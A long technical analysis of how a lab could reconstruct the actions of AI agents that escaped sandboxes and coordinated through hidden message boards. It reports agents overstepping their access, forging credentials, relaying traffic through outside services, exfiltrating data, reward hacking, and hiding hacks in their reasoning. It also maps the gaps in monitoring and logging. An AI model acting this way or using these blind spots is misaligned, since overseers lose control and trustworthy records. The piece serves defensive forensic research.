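A source address can substitute for a token if the scheduler keeps a history of which sandbox had which address. The reliability of this method depends on how closely the store's clock agrees with the scheduler's. Suppose sandboxes live for 17.4 minutes, the median for DeepSeek's containers, and the cluster reassigns each address immediately. If the two clocks may differ by up to 30 seconds, about 6% of requests (60 of every 1,044 seconds) arrive so close to a reassignment that they could belong to either of two sandboxes. If the clocks differ by at most one second, the share drops to 0.2%. Address translation between the sandbox and the store could make the logged address useless for identifying the sandbox, unless the store or a gateway logs the original one.

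Some of these fields evidently existed, because OpenAI's table of events lists a creation request with a success code as confirmation of the first folder on the rebuilt store. If the store kept such codes for all requests, they could show which of the extra messages in METR's transcript-based list never went through.

The operation and source fields also have to account for caching. The store fetched packages from outside and kept copies, so a read request could cause a write. According to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026), agents built the second board in folders of this cache. The first board had used uploaded files, so a search limited to those would have missed the second. Agents also got the store to keep their own container image under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload had downloaded that image,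 but this finding depends on the reliability of the store's read log.

### Records from a compromised host

This join assumes that the store's log is accurate, but agents had administrator access to the store several times. *Secure Network Provenance* (Zhou, Fei and colleagues, 2011) asks what an investigator can still establish when any number of machines may give false answers. In its system, SNooPy, each machine keeps a log in which every entry includes a hash of its own content and the previous hash:

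*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *t*ₖ ‖ *y*ₖ ‖ *c*ₖ),

where *t*ₖ is the time, *y*ₖ the type of entry, *c*ₖ its content, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Changing an old entry changes every later hash. When one machine sends a message, it signs its latest hash and includes the signature. The receiver signs an acknowledgement with its own hash. Each machine therefore holds evidence of what the other's log contained at that moment, and a machine that later rewrites its log will contradict signatures that it has already given away.

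To answer a query, SNooPy fetches a machine's log, replays it and checks whether the machine sent the messages it should have sent. It marks correct steps black and faulty ones red, and uses yellow for steps on machines that have not answered. Zhou and colleagues prove that if misconduct affects at least one correct machine, directly or through a chain of messages, an investigator with enough evidence from the correct machines can trace it to at least one faulty machine. They also prove that a faulty machine cannot make a correct one appear faulty.

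One test used a cluster that was counting words, with one machine tampered with. The cluster reported that the word "squirrel" appeared 10,000 times. A provenance query took 68 seconds and traced 9,993 of those occurrences to the tampered machine, and all but two of the 9,993 were fake.

The guarantee does not cover messages that two compromised machines exchange secretly, or false information a machine gives about its local inputs. The method also requires clocks that agree to within a known margin and programs that behave the same way when replayed. A language model's choices do not meet the replay condition. SNooPy can handle optional steps with rules that state what a machine may do, but such a rule would permit most of what an agent does. SNooPy would mark a message posted on OpenAI's store with a valid credential as black, meaning legitimate. The signatures would still establish which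 sandbox had posted it, because each machine must have its own key.

The percentage increase in traffic depends mostly on message size. SNooPy adds about 365 bytes to each exchange, which increased traffic by 0.2% for a job with large messages. Traffic for a routing program with very small messages rose about sixteenfold, or about fivefold when SNooPy sent messages in batches. Large package downloads would barely be affected, but folder listings and other short requests would produce noticeably more traffic.

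### Cluster control records

System calls describe activity on a machine, while control records describe changes to the cluster. An orchestrator such as Kubernetes, which decides where containers run, can log every request to create or delete a container and the account that made the request. An identity service can log the credentials it issues and the roles that workloads take on, and a cloud provider can log changes to networks and storage.

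These logs are a good place to start because one entry can record a major step. On 19 July, agents created a container with access to its host's disk and opened public entry points into OpenAI's cloud network. Early on 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Finding an account's creation in an identity log should be far easier than finding its effects among system calls. SC Media reports that OpenAI was using AI to help search more than 7 billion logs.

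The alert that began the investigation also came from control records. OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual calls to an identity service from roles belonging to the package store. Such records identify the store's role but not the agent acting through the store, so an investigator needs the store's own log to trace the calls to the agent.

Forged credentials cause a similar problem. Agents with the store's signing key could create administrator tokens that the store accepted as genuine. Comparing the store's log with the identity service's list of issued tokens could expose forged tokens, since they would normally not be on the list.

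After the incident, OpenAI announced several monitoring changes that would supply some of the missing records:

| Announced change | Records it would probably supply | What an investigator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A common baseline for monitoring identity, network and control activity | Identity, orchestrator and cloud logs across research clusters | The run behind each role or address |
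| More sensors on hosts | Unusual process activity and attempts to gain privileges | A mapping between containers and hosts |
| Tripwires and automated probes | Alerts when something touches a decoy or a control fails | Ordinary activity before the alert |
| Tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task | A current list of what each workload is running | A history of that list |

The last change could be the most useful for reconstruction, although OpenAI presents it as a way to stop runs quickly. A tool that can halt every agent on a given task needs a list of the matching workloads. If OpenAI keeps old versions of that list, it will have the scheduler history that the join requires. The list would have to cover all jobs, since agents from different models and evaluations used the message board.

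OpenAI has also removed the package store from its sandbox environment, which closes this channel, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that sandboxes can reach. But agents will still need software packages, and whatever supplies them could become another place to leave messages. OpenAI does not say whether the remaining services will log individual reads or give each run its own identity.

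### Where the trail disappears

Most network traffic is encrypted, so a monitor between two machines can record addresses, times and sizes but not content. An internal service can still log the content of requests it receives, because it decrypts them. For outside traffic, ALASTOR routes web requests through a proxy that decrypts and re-encrypts them, but the proxy can't read data that the agent encrypted before sending. On 12 July, agents encrypted a private 16 MB file from Hugging Face, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Such a proxy would have recorded five unreadable files. A kernel log on the machine that did the encryption could still link those files to the original, and a system like RTAG could replay the process to confirm the link.

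Outside relays also hide the destination. On 26 May, agents set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service at 20:49 UTC and used it for a web search five minutes later. At 21:08 they set up a second relay through the first. From inside OpenAI's network, all of this could look like traffic to Hugging Face. In July, agents also used a public screenshot service to load pages and return them as images, so a text search of the replies for known credentials or file names would have found nothing. Transcripts can fill some of these gaps because they contain the agent's commands. Otherwise, the investigator depends on the relay operator's logs, if the operator kept any.

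Large training jobs constantly move data between accelerators on different machines. Many use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory directly. The kernel helps set up the connection but takes no part in the individual transfers. RTAG monitors ordinary network calls, CLARION adds the kernel's packet filter, and ALASTOR uses system calls and a web proxy, so none of them would record these transfers.

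The kernel can still log which process opened the network device and which memory that process made available, and network cards and switches usually count the bytes they carry. These records may show that two machines exchanged 40 gigabytes, but not whether the data was a routine weight update or a stolen checkpoint. The training software could log each transfer, but an agent that can change this software could also remove the logging.

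Developers can avoid this gap for most agents, because a sandbox for coding or security tasks does not need an RDMA device. OpenAI's account of the July incident does not describe the use of one. The gap matters more when developers let agents run training experiments, since those agents may need the fast network for legitimate work. As a practical compromise, developers can let agents submit training jobs to a service that the agents cannot modify and that logs which machines each job connects and which checkpoints the job reads and writes.

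## Records of the agents and of their training

Host and network logs can show that rollout 9310 downloaded note.txt. They do not record the agent's instructions, its reasoning before the download, or which model version wrote the command. An investigator depends on the harness for this information. The harness is the code that runs between model calls. It builds each prompt, carries out the tool calls and shortens the conversation when it grows too long.

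Ordinary agent logs are poorly suited to forensic reconstruction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing logs and found that they rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. The missing times in OpenAI's transcripts were therefore not unusual. On Who&When, a benchmark of failures in teams of agents, the best of three early methods identified the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases.

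### What to save for each run

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record whenever information crosses a boundary, for example from a file into the prompt or from one agent to another. Adapted to a training cluster, the proposal leads to roughly these fields:

| Field | What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and parent | Identifiers for the rollout, its task, its restarts and the run that started it | A helper agent's actions have no visible origin |
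| Checkpoint | A hash of the weights behind each model call | One transcript mixes several versions of the model |
| Prompt | The exact tokens, with the source of each part | Nobody can tell what the agent had read |
| Reasoning and reply | The exact tokens and the sampling settings | An investigator has only a paraphrase |
| Tool call | A number, the arguments and the start time | The call can't be matched with the host's log |
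| Tool result | The same number, the output, the end time and hashes of changed files | A false result can pass for a real one |
| Compaction | The full text before and the summary after | Lost instructions look like ignored ones |
| Reset | The restored state, the steps it erased and any outside effects that remain | Posts and uploads appear to have no author |
| Authority | Who allowed what, until when, and how often the agent has used the permission | A single approval can cover many actions |

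Compaction matters more than its place in the table suggests because it can remove users' constraints from an agent's prompt. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the programs that condense an agent's history kept an average of 17% of those constraints. An agent that breaks a rule after compaction may no longer have had the rule in its prompt. Merging stored memories causes a similar loss. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the merged memory kept a claim but dropped the limits that its source had placed on using it.

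Saving only the final version of a file is also risky. Researchers who examined faulty patches that had passed their tests found that the fault rarely originated in the edit itself, and judges agreed least about its origin when they had only the finished file.

Shah and Kathrotia built a harness that writes such records and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half contained a planted fault, with 20 runs for each of six kinds, such as a dropped constraint or an approval reused after a rollback. Following the full records backward led to the right step in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. The figure fell to 48.3% when the records lacked the links between content and its sources, and to 65.0% when they lacked the identifiers for permissions and server caches.

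The gap between the full record and the tool log is probably exaggerated, because the same two researchers chose both the faults and the fields. The tool log's 16.7% is 20 of 120 runs, exactly the size of one fault family, so the log may have been enough to identify only one of the six kinds of fault. The comparisons with fields removed are more useful because they suggest which fields to add first. On this evidence, a lab should start by labelling where each piece of the prompt came from.

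### Schemes for agent provenance

Several groups have proposed standard ways to organise these fields. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works and distinguishes what influenced an agent from what supported its conclusions. For example, a false note can cause an agent's action without supporting any conclusion. Someone investigating misconduct mostly needs a record of what influenced the agent, while someone checking an agent's research needs a record of what supported its conclusions.

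The oldest scheme in common use is W3C PROV, a general standard for describing where data came from. Its three core classes are entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). In the running example, note.txt is an entity, the upload is the activity that generated it, and the agent in rollout 4127 is responsible for that activity. The download by rollout 9310 is a second activity that used the same entity. PROV is a vocabulary, so it has no detection rate. Its main advantage is that many scientific workflow systems already use it.

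PROV has no specific types for prompts or model calls. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) add them in *PROV-AGENT*, so users can trace a result through the graph to the tool that produced it, the model call that informed the tool, and the prompt. They applied the scheme to a metal 3D-printing workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model reviews simulation results for each printed layer and chooses the control settings, so one bad decision can affect many later layers. The evaluation showed that such queries are possible but did not measure how often they find the right cause, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The software captures a tool's activity only if a developer has marked that tool in the code, so it suits a cooperative agent with a few known tools better than one that can write and run its own programs.

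Agent-BOM, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, designed for security audits, represents a system as

*B* = (*A*, *V*, *E*, *α*),

where *A* is the set of agents, *V* the nodes, *E* the directed edges, and *α* a function that attaches security information, such as whether a source is trusted. Some nodes stand for lasting things such as models, tools and memories. Others stand for passing states such as goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. An audit rule specifies a starting node, a path backward, a path forward and a set of conditions.

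If the agent in rollout 9310 dropped its assigned task after reading the note, the rule for a hijacked goal would start at the new goal, trace back to an unauthenticated message from another agent, and trace forward to the actions that followed. The designers built a plugin for the agent framework OpenClaw and report that it reconstructed the attack chains in four staged scenarios, including one in which a poisoned memory carried over between sessions. But they assume that nobody can tamper with the operating system, the sandbox or the collection software. A lab cannot safely assume this, because agents broke out of their sandboxes in July.

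*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) is probably the most useful of these schemes for reading long transcripts. It starts from an agent's claim and links it to the commands, files and checks behind it. Kim and colleagues tried it on two coding-agent sessions, one analysing air-quality data and the other adding a function to a graph library. In the second session, the agent's first version passed its tests, and the agent only later checked how the function should handle missing nodes and added a repair. The final code did not distinguish the first version from the repair, but LEDGER's graph kept them separate and linked each to its own test.

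LEDGER's bottom layer comes directly from the session's records. A language model infers the layers above it, and Kim and colleagues warn that the model's choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. METR's AI analysts had the same weakness. In both cases, a reader must be able to open the original record behind every link.

The only one of these schemes designed for agents that cross company boundaries is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the body that sets internet standards. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, define four kinds of record:

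- interaction records, for prompts, replies and approvals
- action records, for what took effect at a tool or service
- delegation records, for authority passed from one party to another
- authorization transition records, for each change in what an agent may do.

Each record contains the identifier of the whole task and a reference to the previous event. Users, agents and services write their own records, and a service logs the request it received regardless of what the agent reports. The authorization transitions, read in order, show what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. The draft contains example records but no test, and its stated expiry date was 19 November 2026.

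These task identifiers, like the request identifiers, would not have linked the agents on OpenAI's message board, because those agents worked on separate tasks and did not delegate work to one another.

Wang and colleagues found few systems that report protecting their records against changes. They found no benchmark that tests a complete chain of agent provenance, so a lab cannot choose among the schemes by measured accuracy. It could reasonably combine them. The harness would write records like those in the draft, and the lab would exchange them in PROV format and read them with a tool like LEDGER.

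### Matching words with actions

All of these schemes can faithfully record a false statement. To check whether the transcript is right about what a command did, an investigator has to compare it with the host's log. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this automatically. The system uses eBPF, the Linux feature behind several of the collectors described earlier, to capture the agent's decrypted messages to and from the model, along with the processes, files and connections that the kernel handles.

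AgentSight connects the two streams in three ways. It follows process lineage, so a program started by the agent's shell is still attributed to the agent. It looks for system activity within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply. It also searches the arguments of later system calls for file names, web addresses and commands from the reply. A second language model then checks the combined trace for anything suspicious.

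In one test, a coding agent had to build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt, disguised as a build step, instructed the agent to send the machine's password file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. Across three ordinary coding tasks, AgentSight increased running time by an average of 2.9% and at most 4.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times per condition and did not count lost events or wrong matches, so the tests show that the matching can work but not how reliable it is.

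A training cluster would also need a different arrangement, because AgentSight relies on the same program calling the model and starting the commands. In Amazon's system, a worker calls the model and the commands run in a sandbox on another machine, so there is no shared process tree. Timing also helps little on a host with thousands of sandboxes, so the tool-call marker described earlier would be more reliable.

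When the two records disagree, there is usually an innocent explanation to rule out first:

| Transcript | Host's record | Ordinary explanation | Serious explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command and a success message | No matching process | The logger lost events, or the harness misreported a failure | The agent falsified the output |
| No command | A changed file or a new connection | An earlier background program, or steps erased by a reset | Another rollout entered the sandbox, or someone deleted entries |
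| Passing test results | A program that prints text, but no test program | The test tool reused stored results | The agent wrote the results itself |
| Reasoning about a routine build | A password file sent to an outside server | The agent followed hidden instructions without recognising them | The reasoning was a cover |

Agreement between the records is weaker evidence than it seems, because most host collectors do not log the content of a program's output. If an agent alters a test program so that it always reports success, the transcript and the host's log will agree about which program ran, but the result will be false. To detect the alteration, an investigator needs hashes of the test program from before and after the change.

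### Behaviour that passes through the weights

When agents started a new message board on 8 July, they no longer had access to the messages on the old one. OpenAI notes that the model behind them had trained while the old board and the unintended internet access existed. The idea of a message board may therefore have survived in the model's weights, where no log of files or connections would record it.

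This is plausible but unproven. Hours of test folders preceded the new board, which looks more like rediscovery than recall. Both accounts could be right, since training can make a model more likely to come up with an idea without giving it any memory of a particular board.

The mechanism is simple. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes *n* attempts at the same task, and the learner compares each attempt's reward *r*ᵢ with the group's average:

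*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*.

The learner then adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and those with a negative *A*ᵢ less likely. Suppose one of eight attempts cheats and earns a reward of 1. If the other seven fail honestly and earn 0, the average is 0.125, and the cheating attempt's *A*ᵢ of 0.875 strongly reinforces it. If the other seven succeed honestly, every reward is 1, so *A*ᵢ is 0 and the update doesn't reinforce cheating. Cheating therefore spreads fastest on tasks that the model can't solve any other way, and OpenAI acknowledges that some broken or impossible tasks end up in its training data.

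OpenAI gives two examples of rewarded misconduct. One agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a way into the environment that held the original, copied the library and received a positive reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular update time, which its interface did not allow. It took control of the underlying system, changed the time and was also rewarded.

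To find out how common this was, OpenAI reviewed reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past rollouts. In the training runs that contributed to the incident, cheating became more common over time, although most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. In one run, agents also probed their infrastructure more often as training went on. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this grew out of legitimate training with a collaboration tool, which taught the model that working with other agents is beneficial.

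These trends and the rewarded examples make a good case that training strengthened the behaviour, but they do not establish how much training contributed. The review relied heavily on the model's reasoning, so a model that became more open about cheating would appear to cheat more. OpenAI has not published the review's error rate. A direct test would repeat part of the training without the rewarded misconduct and compare the results, but this would be expensive.

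### Linking rollouts to checkpoints

To trace a behaviour through training, an investigator needs records for four links:

| Link | Records |
|---|---|
| Rollout to reward | The grader's version, what it could see, each part of the score and any later correction |
| Reward to update | The training step, the rollouts in its batch, the weight given to each and the rollouts left out |
| Update to checkpoint | Hashes of the old and new weights, the training settings and the learner's internal state |
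| Checkpoint to later use | Every run that used the weights, and every model derived from them |

The last link is easy to neglect, as OpenAI found during its response. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the family of research models were shut down. On 29 July they found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. A complete register of checkpoints and their uses should have revealed it sooner.

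Even with perfect records of these links, investigators would face an extreme form of dependency explosion. If each training step uses 10,000 rollouts, a backward trace from the checkpoint after step 1,000 returns ten million rollouts, with no indication of which ones mattered. The records are more useful for ruling out rollouts, since one that finished after a checkpoint was saved, or that the learner discarded, cannot have influenced that checkpoint. An investigator can then search the remaining rollouts for rewarded examples of the behaviour and check whether it became more common in the following checkpoints.

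The records may also be incomplete or false. Proof-of-training-data schemes are meant to let a verifier check that particular data produced particular weights. In outline, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the data, settings and random numbers used between them. It also publishes a hash of each part as it goes, so that any later change to the record can be detected. The verifier then chooses some intervals at random, reruns the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

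The check is more likely to catch false intervals if the verifier repeats more of the run. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 50, it has a 5% chance of catching a single false one. If 60 are false, the chance of catching at least one is about 96%. The comparison also has to allow for small numerical differences, and that tolerance may be large enough to hide the effect of a few rollouts.

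In reinforcement learning, the model generates most of the data. A successful check would establish that a set of rollouts and rewards turned one checkpoint into the next, but not that the grader should have given those rewards. It also would not cover rollouts that the learner never used. A lab investigating its own agents would benefit mainly from being able to test whether its list of rollouts is complete. If the listed rollouts do not reproduce the update, something is missing from the list.

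### Why the same input can give a different output

A model may produce different text when it is run again, even if the random numbers it uses to pick tokens are fixed or it always takes the most likely token. This complicates both training checks and reruns of an agent.

One reason is rounding. A standard 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. The result of a sum can therefore depend on its order:

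(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

A model server processes many requests together, and the number of requests in the group can change the order in which its chips add numbers. This usually changes the results only slightly, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ. If this happened at only one token in 1,000, a 1,000-token reply would be identical about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A million-token transcript would almost never repeat exactly.

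Leftover data on the server can have a larger effect. Model servers cache intermediate calculations to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each reply. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which the cache kept material from a conversation branch the harness had abandoned. This changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. An investigator who reran one of the affected cases on a clean server would get a different decision and might attribute the difference to chance.

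An exact rerun of the model requires the weights, the input tokens, the sampling settings and random numbers, the software version, the type of chip, how the server grouped requests, and the state of its cache. It also requires every tool result, because a changed website or clock would alter the input. A lab is unlikely to save all of this for millions of rollouts.

Most investigations do not need the model to generate the text again. If the harness saved the output tokens, an investigator can feed them back to the saved checkpoint and calculate how likely the model was to write each one. Some training systems already store these probabilities. Small differences from the stored values are normal, but large differences throughout a transcript would suggest that the record names the wrong checkpoint, omits part of the prompt or contains altered text.

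### How far to trust written reasoning

The likelihood test can confirm that a model wrote a piece of reasoning, but not that the reasoning reveals why the model acted. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally extended to the model's reasoning.

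Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the measurements from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause, but a single pair of small runs is weak evidence for the size of the effect in other models.

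The change would have misled anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone. If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, while the number the model openly mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A reviewer counting admissions would have reported a 10% improvement.

The same figures indicate how much a clean transcript is worth. Suppose a fraction *p* of rollouts contain a hack, the model keeps silent about a fraction *s* of those hacks, and honest rollouts never mention hacking. The chance that a rollout with no mention of hacking contains one anyway is

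*ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 20%, this chance roughly triples, from about 2.7% at the start of Google's run to 8.3% at the end, after the penalty. Clean reasoning remains useful evidence in both cases. Even after the penalty, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so searching its reasoning would have found most of them.

The right value of *s* depends on the model and its training. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet. An investigator therefore needs a record of whether any grader could read the reasoning during training. OpenAI plans to use additional reward models to discourage misaligned behaviour during training, but does not say whether they will read the reasoning. If they do, a repeat of its review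 could find less cheating because the models have stopped mentioning it.

Google could measure the silent hacks only because it had evidence from the solutions. A lab can check a random sample of rollouts, including those whose reasoning looks harmless, against file changes, test programs and host logs. It can then estimate *s* for its own model as the share of misconduct in that sample that the reasoning doesn't mention.

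## Tests of provenance systems against known attacks

Nobody has a complete list of what OpenAI's agents did in July, so nobody can say exactly how much the investigators missed. The people who carry out a staged attack know every step, so researchers can check what a provenance tool missed. Security researchers have run such tests for years, mostly with data from DARPA's Transparent Computing programme.

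### The DARPA exercises

In each Transparent Computing exercise, one team attacked a simulated company's web, email and login servers while producing ordinary activity, such as browsing and checking email. Another team recorded what happened on the machines with several provenance collectors. The public data come from the third exercise (E3, in 2018) and the fifth (E5, in 2019). Each dataset is named after its collector, such as THEIA or CADETS.

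OpTC, a later DARPA dataset, is much larger. It covers 500 Windows machines over seven days of normal activity, followed by three days in which attackers also broke into a small number of them. The full data take up a few dozen terabytes.

Attacks make up a tiny share of the recorded events. In *KAIROS*, Cheng, Lv and colleagues (2024) describe an intruder in the E3 THEIA data who enters through a browser, installs several programs, waits a few days and then scans the network from inside a mail program. They attribute about 3,119 of the 32.4 million recorded events, or 0.01%, to the attack.

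The labels that mark which nodes are malicious are inexact. DARPA described the attacks in written reports, and researchers had to work out which log entries matched. The labels used for one detector, ThreaTrace, also count everything within two steps of the attack as malicious. This gives 12,852 malicious nodes for the E3 CADETS dataset, compared with 46 in the labels used for another detector, Orthrus. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) reports that a painstaking manual check found only 41 to 123 malicious nodes per dataset.

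### From graph to alert

KAIROS is a detector that learns what normal activity looks like from a period without attacks. For each new event, a neural network looks at the recent history of the two objects involved, such as a process and a file, and predicts which of nine types the event will be. If the network gave the actual type a probability *p*, the event's error is −ln *p*. An event that the network considered 90% likely has an error of 0.11, and one that it considered 1% likely has an error of 4.6. KAIROS then turns these errors into alerts:

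1. It divides time into 15-minute windows and picks out events whose error is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's average.
2. Among the objects in those events, it keeps the rare ones as suspicious. An object's rarity is ln(*N* / (*N*ᵥ + 1)), where *N* is the number of windows and *N*ᵥ the number that contain the object.
3. It puts windows that share a suspicious object into the same queue, which can connect steps that an intruder took days apart.
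4. It gives each window a score, the average of its high errors, and multiplies the scores in a queue. If the product exceeds a limit set on attack-free data, KAIROS raises an alert.
5. It groups the high-error events in the queue into small graphs for a person to read.

Cheng and colleagues counted a window as an attack window if the intruder did something in it. For OpTC, they used data from six of the 500 machines.

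| Dataset | Events (millions) | Share belonging to the attack | Attack windows flagged | Benign windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 THEIA | 32.4 | 0.010% | 9 of 9 | 2 of 218 |
| E3 CADETS | 10.1 | 0.012% | 4 of 4 | 1 of 175 |
| E3 ClearScope | 9.7 | 0.006% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 114 |
| E5 THEIA | 55.4 | 0.156% | 2 of 2 | 1 of 174 |
| E5 CADETS | 26.5 | 0.003% | 7 of 7 | 9 of 247 |
| E5 ClearScope | 40.0 | 0.010% | 10 of 10 | 5 of 222 |
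| OpTC | 75.0 | 0.045% | 22 of 22 | 16 of 1,226 |

KAIROS flagged all 59 attack windows, so its recall (the share of attack windows it found) was 100%. It also flagged 36 benign windows, so its precision (the share of flagged windows that were attacks) was 62%. Cheng and colleagues argue that 20 of the 36 should not count as mistakes, because they involved programs that the intruder had compromised earlier. That is reasonable, but they made this judgement after seeing the results. Even if all 36 count as mistakes, KAIROS flagged only about 1.5% of benign windows, or one or two a day for each dataset.

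For E3 THEIA, KAIROS's summary graph reduced the 3.4 million events in the flagged windows to 31 and closely matched DARPA's account. The graph left out the browser's connections to the attacker's two addresses, because browsers contact outside addresses all the time. An agent that uploads a file to a package store would be similarly hard to notice.

### Complex detectors and simple ones

The first major doubts came from potential users. For *Are we there yet?* (2023), Dong, Li and colleagues interviewed ten security managers. All ten considered provenance-based products more effective than conventional ones because analysts could follow the connections between alarms. Seven complained about false alarms from the products they knew, and all ten complained about the load on monitored machines. They saw operating cost, including analysts' time, as the main obstacle. Some provenance systems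 needed more than 200 MB of server memory per protected machine, while the industry expected 20 MB. The study also found that designers tended to reduce either the number of alarms or the effort needed to understand each one, but rarely both.

In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading detectors in one framework. A simple neural network called Velox matched the state of the art on five of seven DARPA datasets. Velox predicts an event's type from the names, paths or addresses of the two objects involved. It has no memory of past events and does not use the surrounding graph.

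*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) tests an even simpler method, an allowlist that flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in the training data. On all four E3 datasets in the study, the allowlist beat four learned detectors on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, at thresholds set in advance. On THEIA its F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.25 for the best learned detector, Theseus, and 0.10 for Velox. These scores are all low, and an intruder who used only programs that appeared in the training data would evade the allowlist completely.

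A more complex detector may still help when the logs are detailed enough. Theseus reached an F1 of 0.62 on THEIA with a lower threshold, though Guerra and colleagues found that threshold by trying several on the test data. In THEIA, 87% of the relevant descriptive fields, such as paths and command lines, were filled in, compared with 24% in CADETS, where Theseus did badly. Four datasets are too few to establish the cause, but a lab planning to use a learned detector should probably first check that its collector records these fields.

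The headline scores are also unreliable. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined the code of nine detectors and found that four used attack labels from the test data to choose a model or threshold. Without this advantage, the scores of Velox and Orthrus fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a 0-to-1 measure that combines attacks found and precision. The ranking of the detectors did not change, so there is still some support for simple designs. However, a bug had also given Velox information about how many connections each object had, so its success does not prove that names and paths are enough.

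ThreaTrace is the most extreme example. Moon and colleagues scored its 994 alarms on CADETS in two ways. Only seven alarms were on nodes that ThreaTrace's designers had labelled as malicious, a precision of 0.7%. The published scoring method also counted labelled nodes within two steps of an alarm as detections, and ignored false alarms within two steps of a labelled node. This gave 12,847 detections and 843 false alarms, a precision of 94%.

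### A billion events a day

A detector's false-alarm rate can look tiny and still make the detector unusable. Suppose a system records a billion events a day, 1,000 of them belong to an attack, and the detector catches all 1,000. If it wrongly flags 0.01% of the other events, it produces about 100,000 false alarms a day, and its precision is

1,000 / (1,000 + 100,000) ≈ 1%.

Checking 100,000 false alarms a day, at one minute each, would take more than 200 people working eight-hour days. If the attack made up 0.01% of all events, as in E3 THEIA, there would also be 100,000 attack events, and the same detector would have a precision of 50%. Precision is therefore higher in a test where the attack makes up a larger share of events than it would in practice.

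A billion events is only slightly more than one busy machine could produce in a day. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work that found fewer than 10,000 events a second even on busy machines, which comes to at most 864 million a day.

Many detectors set their threshold at the highest score in a sample of benign data. Moon and colleagues point out that if new benign items resemble a sample of *N* items, each has a 1 / (*N* + 1) chance of exceeding that threshold. Limiting false positives to ten in a billion benign events would therefore require a sample of about 100 million. In one of their tests, using only part of the validation data raised the typical number of false positives from 2 to 464, though the detector's scores had not changed.

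Grouping alarms lets an analyst dismiss a thousand alarms about the same harmless program at once. KAIROS groups events into windows and queues, which is one reason its false-alarm counts are low.

### Detectors on working computers

In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested KAIROS and four other detectors on data from two commercial security services, which protect about 5,000 Windows machines and 10,000 Linux servers. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious item higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

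The five detectors averaged 0.61 in a real attack that installed cryptocurrency-mining software on servers, and 0.57 in a case of long-running data theft. NodLink scored 0.92 and 0.94, while the other four averaged 0.53 and 0.48. NodLink evaluates the content of command lines, and the miners' encoded commands looked very unusual. But in the mining case it also flagged about 40,000 benign items. These came from only about 320 distinct entities, so grouping them by entity would have saved most of the work.

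The data thief was on the machine before anyone installed a detector, so the training data contained the attack, and a detector could have learned to treat it as normal. NodLink still detected the attack because the thief's activity was rare even in that data.

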